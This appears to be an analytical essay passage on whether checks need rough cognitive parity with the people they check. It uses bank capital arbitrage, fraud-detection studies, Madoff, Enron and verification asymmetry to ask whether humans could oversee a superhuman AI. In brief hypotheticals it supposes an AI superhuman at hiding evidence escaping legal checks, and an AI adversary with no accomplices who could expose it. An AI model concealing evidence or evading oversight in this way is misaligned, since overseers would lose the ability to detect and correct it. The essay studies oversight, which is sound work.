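Recent systems have crossed parts of the human range faster than the old board-game programs did. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* uses technical and scientific tests to place people and AI models on one scale. On that scale, models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the field in 2025. Most of the human groups had only two to four data points, and the tests leave out much of what experts do at work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai,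 Rader and colleagues, 2026) also describes rapid but uneven progress past expert scores on well-specified tasks.

When the single scale includes tests of common sense, which people find easy and AI models have found hard, it wrongly ranks the average human above the experts. This happens because researchers had mostly given the common-sense tests to average humans and the difficult science tests to experts. The lab therefore replaced the single scale with four in *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). In late August 2026, the best models were above every human group on science questions. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but still below the experts.

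*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises ranking minds on one line from less to more intelligent. If this criticism is right, "far more capable" has no general meaning, and we have to ask about particular abilities. That doesn't necessarily make checks safer. A system that was superhuman only at hiding evidence might still escape a legal check, because the check usually fails if any one of its steps fails.

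### People who cannot defend themselves

Legal checks don't depend on universal cognitive parity, because they also protect people who can't match their adversaries. A six-year-old who inherits a house can't follow what the trustee does with it, or foresee a theft or respond to one. An unconscious patient is just as helpless during surgery, and many heirs understand little of what the lawyer handling the estate is doing. Yet courts remove dishonest trustees and make them repay what they took, and patients win damages from careless doctors.

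A defender of the parity claim can reply that parity only has to hold between the wrongdoer and whoever steps in, which for the child means a relative, an accountant and a judge. Medical cases fit this reply well. In the conscription data, Swedish physicians outscored Swedish lawyers by about 0.8 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, a wider margin than large-company executives had over lawyers. Lawyers can still sue doctors successfully because other doctors will testify about what a competent colleague would have done. The judge doesn't need to know surgery but does have to decide which expert to believe, which is easier when the experts on each side can expose each other's mistakes.

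I think the reply is correct about these cases, but it could make the claim impossible to test.

Someone defending the claim that checks require rough cognitive parity could explain away any counterexample by finding some able person behind the check that worked. To make the claim testable, the defender has to say in advance who the enforcers are, and accept that the claim is wrong if a check works even though those enforcers, alone or together, could not match the adversary.

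Able enforcers are also not enough. A guardian who isolates an elderly relative from family and friends can steal for years, even if any accountant would spot the theft within an hour of opening the books, because the enforcers lack information or nobody cares enough to look.

The reply is weakest when the adversary has no peers. Suppose only one surgeon in the world could perform a certain operation. Other doctors could count how many patients died, but they would struggle to say whether a particular death was avoidable. Every human expert would be in roughly that position when judging a superhuman system. A court would then have to judge the system by its results, or find another AI system to serve as expert witness.

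## Regulatory arbitrage and the skill gap between firms and regulators

There may be a lasting capability gap between banks and their supervisors. Banks can outbid public agencies for talented people, and they use some of that talent to reduce what regulation costs them. If checks depend on parity, bank regulation should work worst where the two sides' staff are most unequal in skill.

### How arbitrage works

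*Regulatory arbitrage* means restructuring an activity, often legally, to avoid a rule's burden without changing the activity's substance. It is possible because regulators usually can't observe what they care about, so they write rules about something they can observe.

Bank capital rules are a good example. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who bear losses before depositors do. Governments set a minimum because deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout otherwise encourage banks to gamble with too little of their owners' money. Ideally the minimum would rise with the risk a bank takes. The first Basel agreement, an international standard from 1988, approximated risk by sorting assets into classes with weights from 0 to 100 per cent. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its weight and needed capital worth at least 8 per cent of the total.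 An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 per cent, whether the company was solid or close to failure.

Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of its loans to companies. It has lent €1 billion to solid companies, and 0.2 per cent of that defaults in an average year, so it expects €2 million of defaults and needs €80 million of capital. It then sells these loans and lends €100 million to shaky companies with a default rate of 2 per cent. It still expects €2 million of defaults, and if interest rates reflect risk, it earns about the same reward for bearing them. But it now needs only €8 million of capital. The bank has described every loan truthfully and obeyed the rule, yet it holds a tenth as much capital against the same expected defaults.

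Ordinary planning also lowers the cost of complying with a rule, but in ways the rule-makers wanted or don't mind. A bank that moves from company loans into safe government bonds needs less capital because it is taking less risk. Fraud involves a false statement or concealment, as when a bank reports a loan to a shipping company as a loan to a government. Arbitrage defeats the rule's purpose even though the firm's statements are true.

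Courts sometimes move these boundaries afterwards, as one did when it disallowed Long-Term Capital's tax loss. Arbitrage is also harder to distinguish from fraud when a rule relies on someone's judgement. A bank that has to estimate a borrower's probability of default can choose the low end of a reasonable range without telling a provable lie.

Regulatory arbitrage is a useful test of the parity claim because it can succeed without secrecy. A fraudster may beat a much abler investigator just by hiding a document. Arbitrage done in the open works when regulators fail to foresee a move or can't counter it. However, they may see the move but lack the legal power to stop it.

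### Why bankers may be more skilled

Many people believe that financial regulators are less able than the bankers they supervise. In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) built a model to explain why this would be true. In the model, bankers are more skilled because people like working as regulators, and the gap exists even when public agencies have enough money to hire the best people.

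Workers in the model have either high or low skill and choose between a bank and a regulatory agency. A high-skill worker is better at both jobs, by the same ratio. Banks compete for staff until each worker's expected pay equals what that worker earns for the bank. Regulators also get a benefit other than money, such as the satisfaction of public service or training that will help them later. Bankers get chances to misbehave for personal gain. To attract someone, an agency must therefore offer at least

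banker's pay − (benefit of regulatory work − expected gain from misbehaviour)

In a summary of their argument, Bond and Glode suppose that a high-skill worker is worth $600,000 to a bank and a low-skill worker $300,000, and that either would take a pay cut of $150,000 to be a regulator. The agency then has to pay $450,000 for the high-skill worker and $150,000 for the low-skill one, which is three times as much for someone who is only twice as good. An agency that wants the most work for its money hires low-skill workers until there are none left. A larger budget lets it hire more regulators, but bankers remain more skilled on average.

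The result reverses if misbehaviour is worth more to a worker than the benefit of being a regulator. Bond and Glode suggest that this may be true of criminals and the police, in which case the police would be the more skilled side.

In the model, misbehaviour also increases when banking booms. As banks' projects become more profitable, bankers' pay rises, and agencies with fixed budgets can afford fewer people. The most skilled regulators leave. Fewer and less skilled regulators then supervise more bankers, so a banker who misbehaves is less likely to be penalised. Cutting the agencies' budget has the same effect.

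Bond and Glode explain how a capability gap could arise, but their model leaves out the parity claim's main reason for worrying about one, which is that some schemes may be too clever for low-skill regulators to understand. In the model, the chance of catching a banker depends on the number and skill of the regulators, not on the banker's skill. If high-skill regulators uncover the truth two times in three and low-skill regulators one time in three, two low-skill regulators can replace one high-skill regulator.

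This assumption matters for policy. Bond and Glode conclude that, for a given budget, hiring less skilled regulators is efficient and paying for the most skilled would make regulation less effective overall. But if only the most skilled people can understand some schemes, an agency that did not hire them would miss those schemes no matter how many other staff it had.

### Who leaves the regulators

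*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tracks workers' moves between US banking regulators and the private sector from 1988 to 2013, using about 35,000 CVs that current and former employees of the regulators had posted on a professional networking site.

Regulators lost staff when the economy was strong and gained staff when it was weak. Outside recessions, about 3.5 per cent of the people in the sample left a regulator for the private sector each year in the 1990s, with a peak of 5 per cent. Moves from the private sector to regulators stayed near 3 per cent until the mid-2000s, so the changes in staffing came mainly from departures. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators hired many more people, probably because new laws required more supervision.

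Regulators have also found it harder to keep staff. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. Better-educated employees left sooner. These findings fit Bond and Glode's account, in which banks attract the most skilled workers.

However, Lucca and colleagues found no significant difference between education levels in how strongly people's moves followed the business cycle. The model predicts that booms draw away the most able regulators in particular, which the CVs don't show. The prediction could still be right, since education is a crude measure of ability and the sample covers all kinds of employees, not just bank examiners.

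Lucca and colleagues found that more people left the regulators through this "revolving door" when and where enforcement was strict, and that even more joined. If most regulators went easy on banks in the hope of a job, as is often suspected, fewer should move to the private sector under strict enforcement. The finding suggests that banks are paying for knowledge of the rules more than for favours, although Lucca and colleagues caution that they can't rule out favours in particular cases. Regulators who expect to sell their expertise may also have a reason to prefer complicated rules, which could leave more room for arbitrage even if nobody is lenient.

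### German banks and their own risk models

The second Basel agreement was meant to end the arbitrage that crude risk classes allowed. It let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own statistical models and tied required capital to those estimates. In *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied what happened after Germany introduced the system in 2007.

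The most important estimate was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. A bank could also keep the old fixed weights, and most did, because the models were expensive to run. In Behn and colleagues' data on 1,603 German banks, only 45 adopted the models. These were mostly very large banks, and together they made about half the loans in the sample. Many banks of this kind run more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

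Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital. They dealt with applications in turn and withheld approval from models they didn't yet trust, so banks moved their loans to the new system in stages over as long as five years. Banks also reported default estimates for loans they hadn't yet moved, but those estimates had no effect on capital.

Because of this delay, a company could have loans from two large banks when only one had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the bank that had moved its loan could save capital by choosing a low number. Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year and found that the estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they determined capital. Correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement on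 a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

The averages below come from Behn and colleagues and cover the 45 banks' loans from 2008 to 2012. The risk weights in both columns use the new formula, so differences in the rules don't affect the comparison.

| | Loans still under fixed weights | Loans under the banks' models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
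| Risk weight under the new formula | 59% | 49% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The loans that banks described as safer defaulted more often. In an earlier working-paper version, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The order in which loans moved to the new system probably doesn't explain this, because banks had to start with the models that had the best data and track record, which should have made those estimates more accurate.

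The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under the formula, a small reduction in the estimate saves much more capital on a safe loan than on a risky one. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. For every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, banks needed €1.90 of capital, but would have needed €6.10 at the actual default rate. Among the riskiest quarter, the default rate was only 1.2 times the estimate.

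Banks that were short of capital also reported lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year, as did banks that earned more of their income from lending. In total, Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 per cent more than the banks needed for the unsecured part of these loans.

The banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans. Those estimates did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, and a sudden fall would have attracted the supervisors' attention. The underestimation was worse for new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before it.

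Large banks gained at the expense of small ones. The banks with models needed less capital, so they increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. The reform was intended to make banks safer, but it gave a cost advantage to the banks whose failure would probably do the most damage.

### Skill, information or incentive

Behn and colleagues think the banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not accuse them of outright fraud. The pattern of errors is good evidence that incentives mattered, since careless or unlucky modelling would not favour the loans and banks with the most to gain. But incentives explain why banks wanted low estimates, not how they got them past the supervisors.

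Banks can understate risk partly because they have information that supervisors lack. Loan officers know things about a borrower that aren't in its accounts, such as how good its managers are. If they leave out the bad news, the estimated risk falls without any change to the approved model. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates on the loans. Banks charged more for the loans they described as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

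The estimates on new loans could be too low even if every bank was honest. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic estimate may offer the best terms and win. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this explanation, but the interest rates suggest it is incomplete, because an over-optimistic bank should charge less.

The evidence that superior skill explains the result is weaker. Large banks do spend heavily on consultants and lawyers to help with complex rules. Yet among the 45 banks, the larger ones, which presumably had the most expertise, understated default probabilities less than the smaller ones did. They may have had other ways of saving capital. Some banks used a version of the system that let them estimate the size of losses as well as the chance of default, and the gap between reported risk and actual losses was wider under that version. That comparison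 shows the effect of more discretion, which a bank could exploit without being cleverer than its supervisor.

The way the pattern was discovered is also evidence against skill as the main explanation. Three economists found it by comparing estimates with defaults across all the banks, using data from Germany's central bank. They worked out many of the missing interest rates from repayment records and company accounts. The supervisors were checking hundreds of models one at a time, each with few defaults to learn from. They seem to have lacked time, staff and a combined view of the data more than the ability to understand what the banks were doing. Behn and colleagues add that the supervisors might have been too close to the banks to object, though their data can't settle this.

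Regulators took about ten years to respond, and banks benefited from the lower capital requirements throughout. Reforms agreed in 2017 set stricter minimum values for default estimates and limited how far a bank's models could reduce its total capital requirement. In the same year, the European Central Bank began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models. In 1977, the economist Edward Kane had described a similar cycle in credit markets, where controls and market adaptation "chase each other round and round".

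### Jane Street in India

The German supervisors could have learned the truth by waiting to see which borrowers defaulted. In some disputes no later event settles the question, and even a checker with complete records may be unable to say whether a clever trade broke the rules.

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's financial markets regulator, issued an interim order against the American trading firm Jane Street. It barred four of the firm's companies from the Indian market until they deposited about 48.4 billion rupees (roughly $500 million), its estimate of their unlawful gains. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports SEBI's allegation that Jane Street bought large quantities of bank shares and related futures in the morning to push up the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares.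 At the same time, the firm allegedly built up a position in options that would profit if the index fell. If the index then dropped back, the firm could make more on the options than it lost on the shares.

Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the shares rose or fell regardless of what the firm did, and rose when it was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026).

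Jane Street also claims that specialists had already examined its trading and found no evidence of manipulation. It cites a November 2024 report by the National Stock Exchange and a report by SEBI's surveillance department from the following month. Kochuveedan reports that, according to the firm, both covered January 2023 to April 2024. SEBI's order covers trading up to March 2025, so the investigators behind it had eleven more months of evidence. If Jane Street has described the reports accurately, trained people looked at much of the same trading and reached different conclusions, though that wouldn't show who was right.

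The appeal before the tribunal seeks documents and doesn't challenge the order itself. Jane Street wants full trading records, communications between SEBI and the exchange, and the complaint that it says prompted the new investigation. SEBI's lawyer called the requests "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). He said that SEBI had already handed over 10 gigabytes of data. He also said that the firm had delayed the case by a year and a half and still hadn't replied to the order.

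At a hearing on 7 October 2026, the tribunal asked SEBI to list the documents it had shared with Jane Street beyond its legal duty, as reported in Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). The hearing was due to continue the next day, and the tribunal had not yet ruled on the documents. SEBI was still investigating and had made no final finding. Jane Street had paid the deposit and SEBI had lifted the ban, but the firm had not resumed trading in India.

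The case is difficult because an honest trader might do much the same thing as a manipulator. Suppose the price of options implies a higher value for the index than the share prices do. A trader can buy the cheap shares and bet against the index through the expensive options, which tends to bring the two prices together. These purchases also push up the share prices. Trading records contain the price, size and time of each order, but not the reason for it, and they can't show where the index would have gone without those orders. A court has to infer both, probably with the help of experts who disagree. A more capable firm might be better at designing trades that always have a believable innocent explanation.

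SEBI's legal authority partly makes up for this difficulty. It could hold the disputed money while the argument continued, and the interim order left Jane Street to justify getting the money back. Once a regulator suspects a pattern, it can also look for it elsewhere. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 SEBI accused two related entities of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller shares and profit from options.

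### Wider gaps

The evidence from finance gives the parity claim some indirect support. Regulators do lose staff in booms, and Bond and Glode give a plausible reason to expect more misbehaviour as a result. But Lucca and colleagues did not measure misbehaviour, and Behn and colleagues did not measure skill. A convincing test would have to track both skill and misbehaviour in the same agencies, and allow for booms also leaving fewer regulators to watch more bankers.

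It is also hard to extrapolate from these cases to a much larger skill gap. In Bond and Glode's model, the number of useful investigations is proportional to the number of regulators multiplied by each one's chance of success. An agency can make up for a halved chance by doubling its staff, but no realistic budget can make up for a chance of one in a million, and extra staff are useless if the chance is zero. Human regulators seem far from zero. The US tax authority understood Long-Term Capital's scheme, and three economists worked out what the German banks had done.

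Like enforcement records, though, these examples leave out schemes that nobody noticed. An AI system might find many more loopholes, but we can't infer from data on banks run by people how much this would reduce a regulator's chance of success.

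## How sophisticated fraud is found, and how much is missed

Researchers can estimate how many frauds go unnoticed by studying companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. This happened to hundreds of American companies when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed.

### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to fear taking on another Enron. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for the next scandal among these companies.

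*How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. These frauds started before anyone expected the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients, so that scrutiny couldn't have deterred them.

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. In that case, the share of former clients caught is the true share of companies committing fraud, and

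detection rate in normal times = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct. The numbers of companies below follow from the totals and detection rates they published.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud found through auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
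| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is that 33 per cent of frauds are detected in normal times (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 45 per cent), so about two in three go undetected. This estimate combines the top two rows, where new auditors were most likely to find any fraud that existed.

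In an average year between 1998 and early 2005, 3.39 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a substantial settlement. Dividing by the estimated detection rate of 0.332 implies that about 10 per cent of large public companies were committing securities fraud each year, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 14. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before any court ruled on intent. The estimate also applies a detection rate based mostly on corrected accounts to a wider class of frauds. Using the detection rate for the lawsuits themselves, 0.47, would give about 7 per cent.

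The assumption that Andersen's clients were typical seems reasonable. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, they looked no worse than other companies. When Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, they found no significant difference.

The assumption that every fraud was exposed is surely false, and it makes the estimate of missed fraud too low. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the frauds among former clients, the detection rate in normal times would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 26 per cent. The Enron scandal probably also made auditors and regulators more careful with other companies, which would narrow the gap between the two groups and lower the estimate of missed fraud further. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their figure for undetected fraud as a lower bound. They cite a rival model of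 accounting manipulation, broadly defined, that puts the chance of detection at only 6 per cent.

Under Becker's condition, a one-in-three chance of detection deters fraud only if the total penalty is more than three times the gain.

The experiment also gives some evidence about why frauds go undetected. The people who exposed the extra frauds after 2001 were mostly the same kinds of auditors, journalists and investors as before, but they had a stronger reason to look. Detecting these frauds, at least, seems to have required more effort rather than more intelligence.

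### Who brings fraud to light

The same three economists had earlier studied who exposed each reported fraud in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that no single group exposed more than a fifth of the cases. In the working-paper version, employees exposed 19 per cent, industry regulators 16 per cent and the media 14 per cent. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened corporate accounting after Enron, people with an explicit duty to find fraud discovered only 35 per cent of cases. Afterwards, they discovered slightly over half.

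Access to information and the prospect of a reward helped explain who reported fraud. The study didn't measure how clever the informants were, so cleverness may have mattered too. But an employee who sees a false invoice can report it without outsmarting the person who wrote it.

Tips are even more important in frauds that people commit against their own employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, internal audits 15 per cent, and external audits only about 2 per cent. Just over half of the tips came from employees, and most of the others came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources.

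If superior intelligence were the main thing that protected fraudsters, the more educated ones should get away with more. They do steal more. The median loss was $55,000 when the offender had at most finished secondary school and $234,000 when the offender had a postgraduate degree. But educated people also tend to hold jobs that give them access to more money, and seniority had a larger effect:

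| Offender's position | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |

Executives can overrule the people who check them, so authority could explain this pattern without any difference in ability. The Swedish conscription scores support this explanation, since the heads of large companies scored only slightly higher than lawyers. Most methods in the ACFE cases were also crude. The most common way to hide a fraud was to forge a paper document, and in 11 per cent of cases the offender did not try to hide it.

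### Madoff and the calls nobody followed up

Bernard Madoff ran what was probably the largest Ponzi scheme in history, paying earlier investors with money from new ones. He claimed to buy shares in large companies and use options to limit both gains and losses, but he wasn't making the trades.

Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston, began looking at Madoff's results around the end of 1999 because his employer wanted to sell a similar product. He recalls that he suspected fraud within five minutes and believed he had proved it within four hours (Markopolos, 2009, *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*). Madoff had reported a loss in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 share index had fallen in 28. His returns also had almost no correlation with the market that was supposed to produce them. Using trading figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, Markopolos saw in less than half an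 hour that too few options existed for Madoff's strategy.

Markopolos didn't yet know what kind of fraud it was. He thought Madoff might be trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders, which would have made the profits real but illegal. In 2002 he learned that Madoff was still taking new money, which a Ponzi scheme always needs. Someone trading ahead of customers would not want new money, because it would lower his returns and make him easier to catch.

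He sent versions of his analysis to the SEC, the main US securities regulator, in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the 2005 version, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) describes what the SEC did with this and other warnings. Kotz, the agency's inspector general (its internal investigator), found that it had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and had carried out two investigations and three examinations. Its staff never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff's trades had taken place.

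SEC examiners came close to catching Madoff several times. In 1992, they wanted records from the clearing house, the central body that would have recorded any real trades, but got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, they drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data but didn't send it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. Another team asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use, which replied that his account showed no activity for the period, but the official who received the answer did nothing about it. ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* reports that Madoff gave investigators his clearing-house account number in 2006 and assumed the scheme would be over by Monday, but nobody checked the account.

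Markopolos blames a gap in skill. In his 2005 submission, which Skinner (2008) quotes, he wrote that very few people in the world had the mathematics to manage such products. He testified that most of the SEC lawyers he dealt with couldn't follow his argument. The evidence partly supports him. A review published by the SEC (2009) found that its examiners hadn't understood how Madoff supposedly executed and settled his trades, and Kotz describes the teams as relatively inexperienced.

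But this was mostly a lack of training, which a modest amount of explanation could fix. Mike Garrity, an SEC branch chief in Boston, found some of the mathematics difficult but understood the case after several hours with Markopolos at a whiteboard. Asking a clearing house whether a trade happened takes no mathematics. Madoff was not an especially able adversary either. Markopolos noticed that Madoff compared his performance with the wrong share index, and thought he showed "a startling lack of sophistication".

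The SEC's staff seem to have trusted what they had learned from Madoff over an outsider's calculations. In the emails collected as *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting* (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005), the examiner Peter Lamore wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money and was on "a fishing expedition". Lamore also thought Markopolos lacked the SEC's detailed understanding of Madoff's business. Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced the staff.

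Private investors with no legal power to demand documents did better. Several firms looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. In the email *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (2009), Markopolos passed on a second-hand story about a fund manager who asked Madoff for records of individual trades, found that none matched the public record of prices, and withdrew the fund's money. This protected the fund's own clients, but other people kept investing. Madoff reassured those who had doubts by telling them that the SEC had examined him, so the failed examination itself did some harm.

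Madoff's scheme ended in December 2008, when investors who needed cash during the financial crisis asked to withdraw more than he had. Many went to him first because they thought their money was safest and easiest to withdraw there. Their withdrawals acted as a market check and ended the fraud, even though most of these investors suspected nothing.

The legal check failed in the Madoff case even though the investigators and Madoff had roughly equal cognitive ability. The investigators could understand the fraud, and one outsider had done nearly all the work for them, so a gap in ability can't explain why nobody acted on replies that showed no trading.

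### Enron and the use of complexity

Enron's fraud was harder to understand than Madoff's. Madoff described a fairly standard strategy and lied about carrying it out. Enron had real contracts, but they were so numerous and entangled that few readers of its accounts could tell how much it stood to lose.

Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and ran partnerships that did business with Enron. Some related entities promised to compensate Enron if certain investments lost value, which allowed it to leave those losses out of its profits. But these entities depended largely on Enron's own shares to pay, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When its share price fell, the promises became worthless.

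A checker could have exposed Madoff by confirming one fact. With Enron, a checker had to trace a chain of contracts and work out who would ultimately bear the loss. A good accountant could understand each contract, but there were far more than an outside analyst had time to read. This kind of complexity gives an adversary some of the advantages of being cleverer than the checkers without actually being so, because complicating a structure can take less work than untangling it.

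Even so, people could follow the scheme once they had the documents and enough staff. A committee of Enron's board published a detailed account of the partnerships within about two months of the bankruptcy. The short seller Jim Chanos had started betting against the shares about a year before the bankruptcy. He couldn't make sense of the notes on the partnerships either, but he could see that Enron earned very little on its capital for the risks it took.

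Complexity was only one of the things that protected Enron. Its auditor, Andersen, said Enron had withheld important information, and Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron. The case therefore shows that complexity can delay checkers of similar ability, but we can't tell from it how much of the delay was due to complexity.

### Turning accomplices into checkers

A large fraud usually takes more than one person. Companies often have one employee approve a payment and another record it, so a thief may have to recruit one of them to get past both checks. Somebody also has to forge the statements, answer the auditors and move the money. In the ACFE survey, about half of the cases involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone offender and $324,000 for groups of three or more.

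Each accomplice could also expose the fraud. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. With 20 accomplices, the chance that at least one reports it within five years is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. Real accomplices are not independent, because the organiser chooses them for their loyalty and can pay or frighten them all. Dyck and colleagues note that Madoff paid his staff lavishly to keep quiet. In the ACFE cases, the median fraud lasted 12 months whether one, two or more people took part, so larger groups do not seem to get caught sooner. Accomplices may help to hide a fraud about as much as they risk exposing it.

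Employees who report fraud generally seem to lose by it, according to the passage from the 2010 study quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010), but rewards can change that. Fraud against the US government is an exception because people who bring evidence can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these payments affected detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits.

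The SEC offered much less when Markopolos approached it. He told the agency in 2005 that its rewards basically covered only insider trading, so he would have earned nothing for exposing a Ponzi scheme. After the financial crisis, Congress created a broader programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects in larger cases.

Leniency works on people who are already guilty. Authorities that investigate price-fixing cartels often spare the first member to confess, and only the first. To see why this is effective, suppose that two accomplices each face five years in prison if caught, and that the chance of being caught is 20 per cent as long as both stay silent. Each then expects one year in prison. Suppose also that confessing would mean giving up money that each values as much as avoiding two years in prison. Without leniency, neither has any reason to confess.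 With it, confession costs two years' worth of money and no prison, while silence costs

5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q years

where q is the chance that the other one confesses first. Silence becomes the worse choice as soon as q exceeds 25 per cent. Each accomplice also knows that the other is making the same calculation, so a small suspicion can grow quickly.

A confession first exposed the fraud in only about 1 per cent of the ACFE cases. This is weak evidence about whether leniency encourages confession, because most people who steal from their employer have not been promised leniency.

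Informants matter for the parity claim because they can make up for a large capability gap. A regulator who might never have worked out a scheme can learn about it from a bookkeeper who helped run it. Neither of them needs to be as clever as the organiser, although somebody has to take the bookkeeper seriously. But this works only if the adversary needs people who might betray it, and an AI adversary might need no human accomplices.

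### The frauds that nobody has found

Almost everything known about fraud comes from frauds that were discovered. The ACFE's members can only report cases they investigated, and the Madoff and Enron frauds became famous because they collapsed. If the most intelligent fraudsters are rarely caught, this sample would understate how intelligent fraudsters are and how much their intelligence helps them.

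A fraud can last a long time without being brilliant. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for about 20 years, partly by making bad acquisitions.

Stock-option backdating is a better example of a method that escaped notice because nobody had thought of looking for it. Companies often pay executives in options, which let them buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant. A company could secretly make the options more valuable by pretending it had granted them on an earlier day, when the price was low. According to Dyck and colleagues, nobody outside understood this practice until a study by the economist Erik Lie in 2005. The intense search of Andersen's former clients from 2001 to 2003 had not uncovered it, though fairly simple statistics were enough once someone thought to look. Other researchers then examined the previous decade and found that about 12 per cent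 of companies had executives or directors who were suspiciously "lucky", receiving options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest.

The Andersen experiment reduces the selection problem by counting frauds that would normally have stayed hidden, but it still misses frauds that even intense scrutiny can't find. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 companies, 90 are committing frauds that intense scrutiny would find, and 30 are committing frauds that no one could find. Normal scrutiny catches 30 companies and intense scrutiny catches 90, so the experiment gives a detection rate of one third. The true rate is 30 out of 120, or a quarter. If 210 companies were committing undetectable frauds, the true rate would be one in ten, but the experiment would still give one third.

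## Checking what one could not have produced

Simple statistics exposed stock-option backdating once an economist thought to look. Checking a claim can be far easier than coming up with it. Where it is, a checker without cognitive parity may still be able to restrain an adversary whose work it could never have done.

To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633, someone working by hand might try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed with the 24th prime number. Someone who is told that the answer is 89 and 97 can check it with one multiplication.

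*Verification asymmetry* means that some answers are much easier to check than to find. The gap often grows with the size of the problem. If a 40-digit number is the product of two 20-digit primes, finding them by trying primes in order would take over a hundred million billion divisions, but checking them takes one long multiplication. Computers have faster ways to find the factors, but the checker doesn't need to know these methods or trust whoever found the factors. An answer from a superhuman system is therefore no harder to check than the same answer from a child.

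### Catching an all-powerful liar

The puzzle is easy to check because the solver can show the answer. For other claims, the claimant has nothing obvious to show. Suppose someone has two wiring diagrams, each with 100 numbered terminals, and claims that they represent different circuits, meaning that no renumbering of the terminals would turn one into the other. Checking this by trying every renumbering would take about 10^158 attempts.

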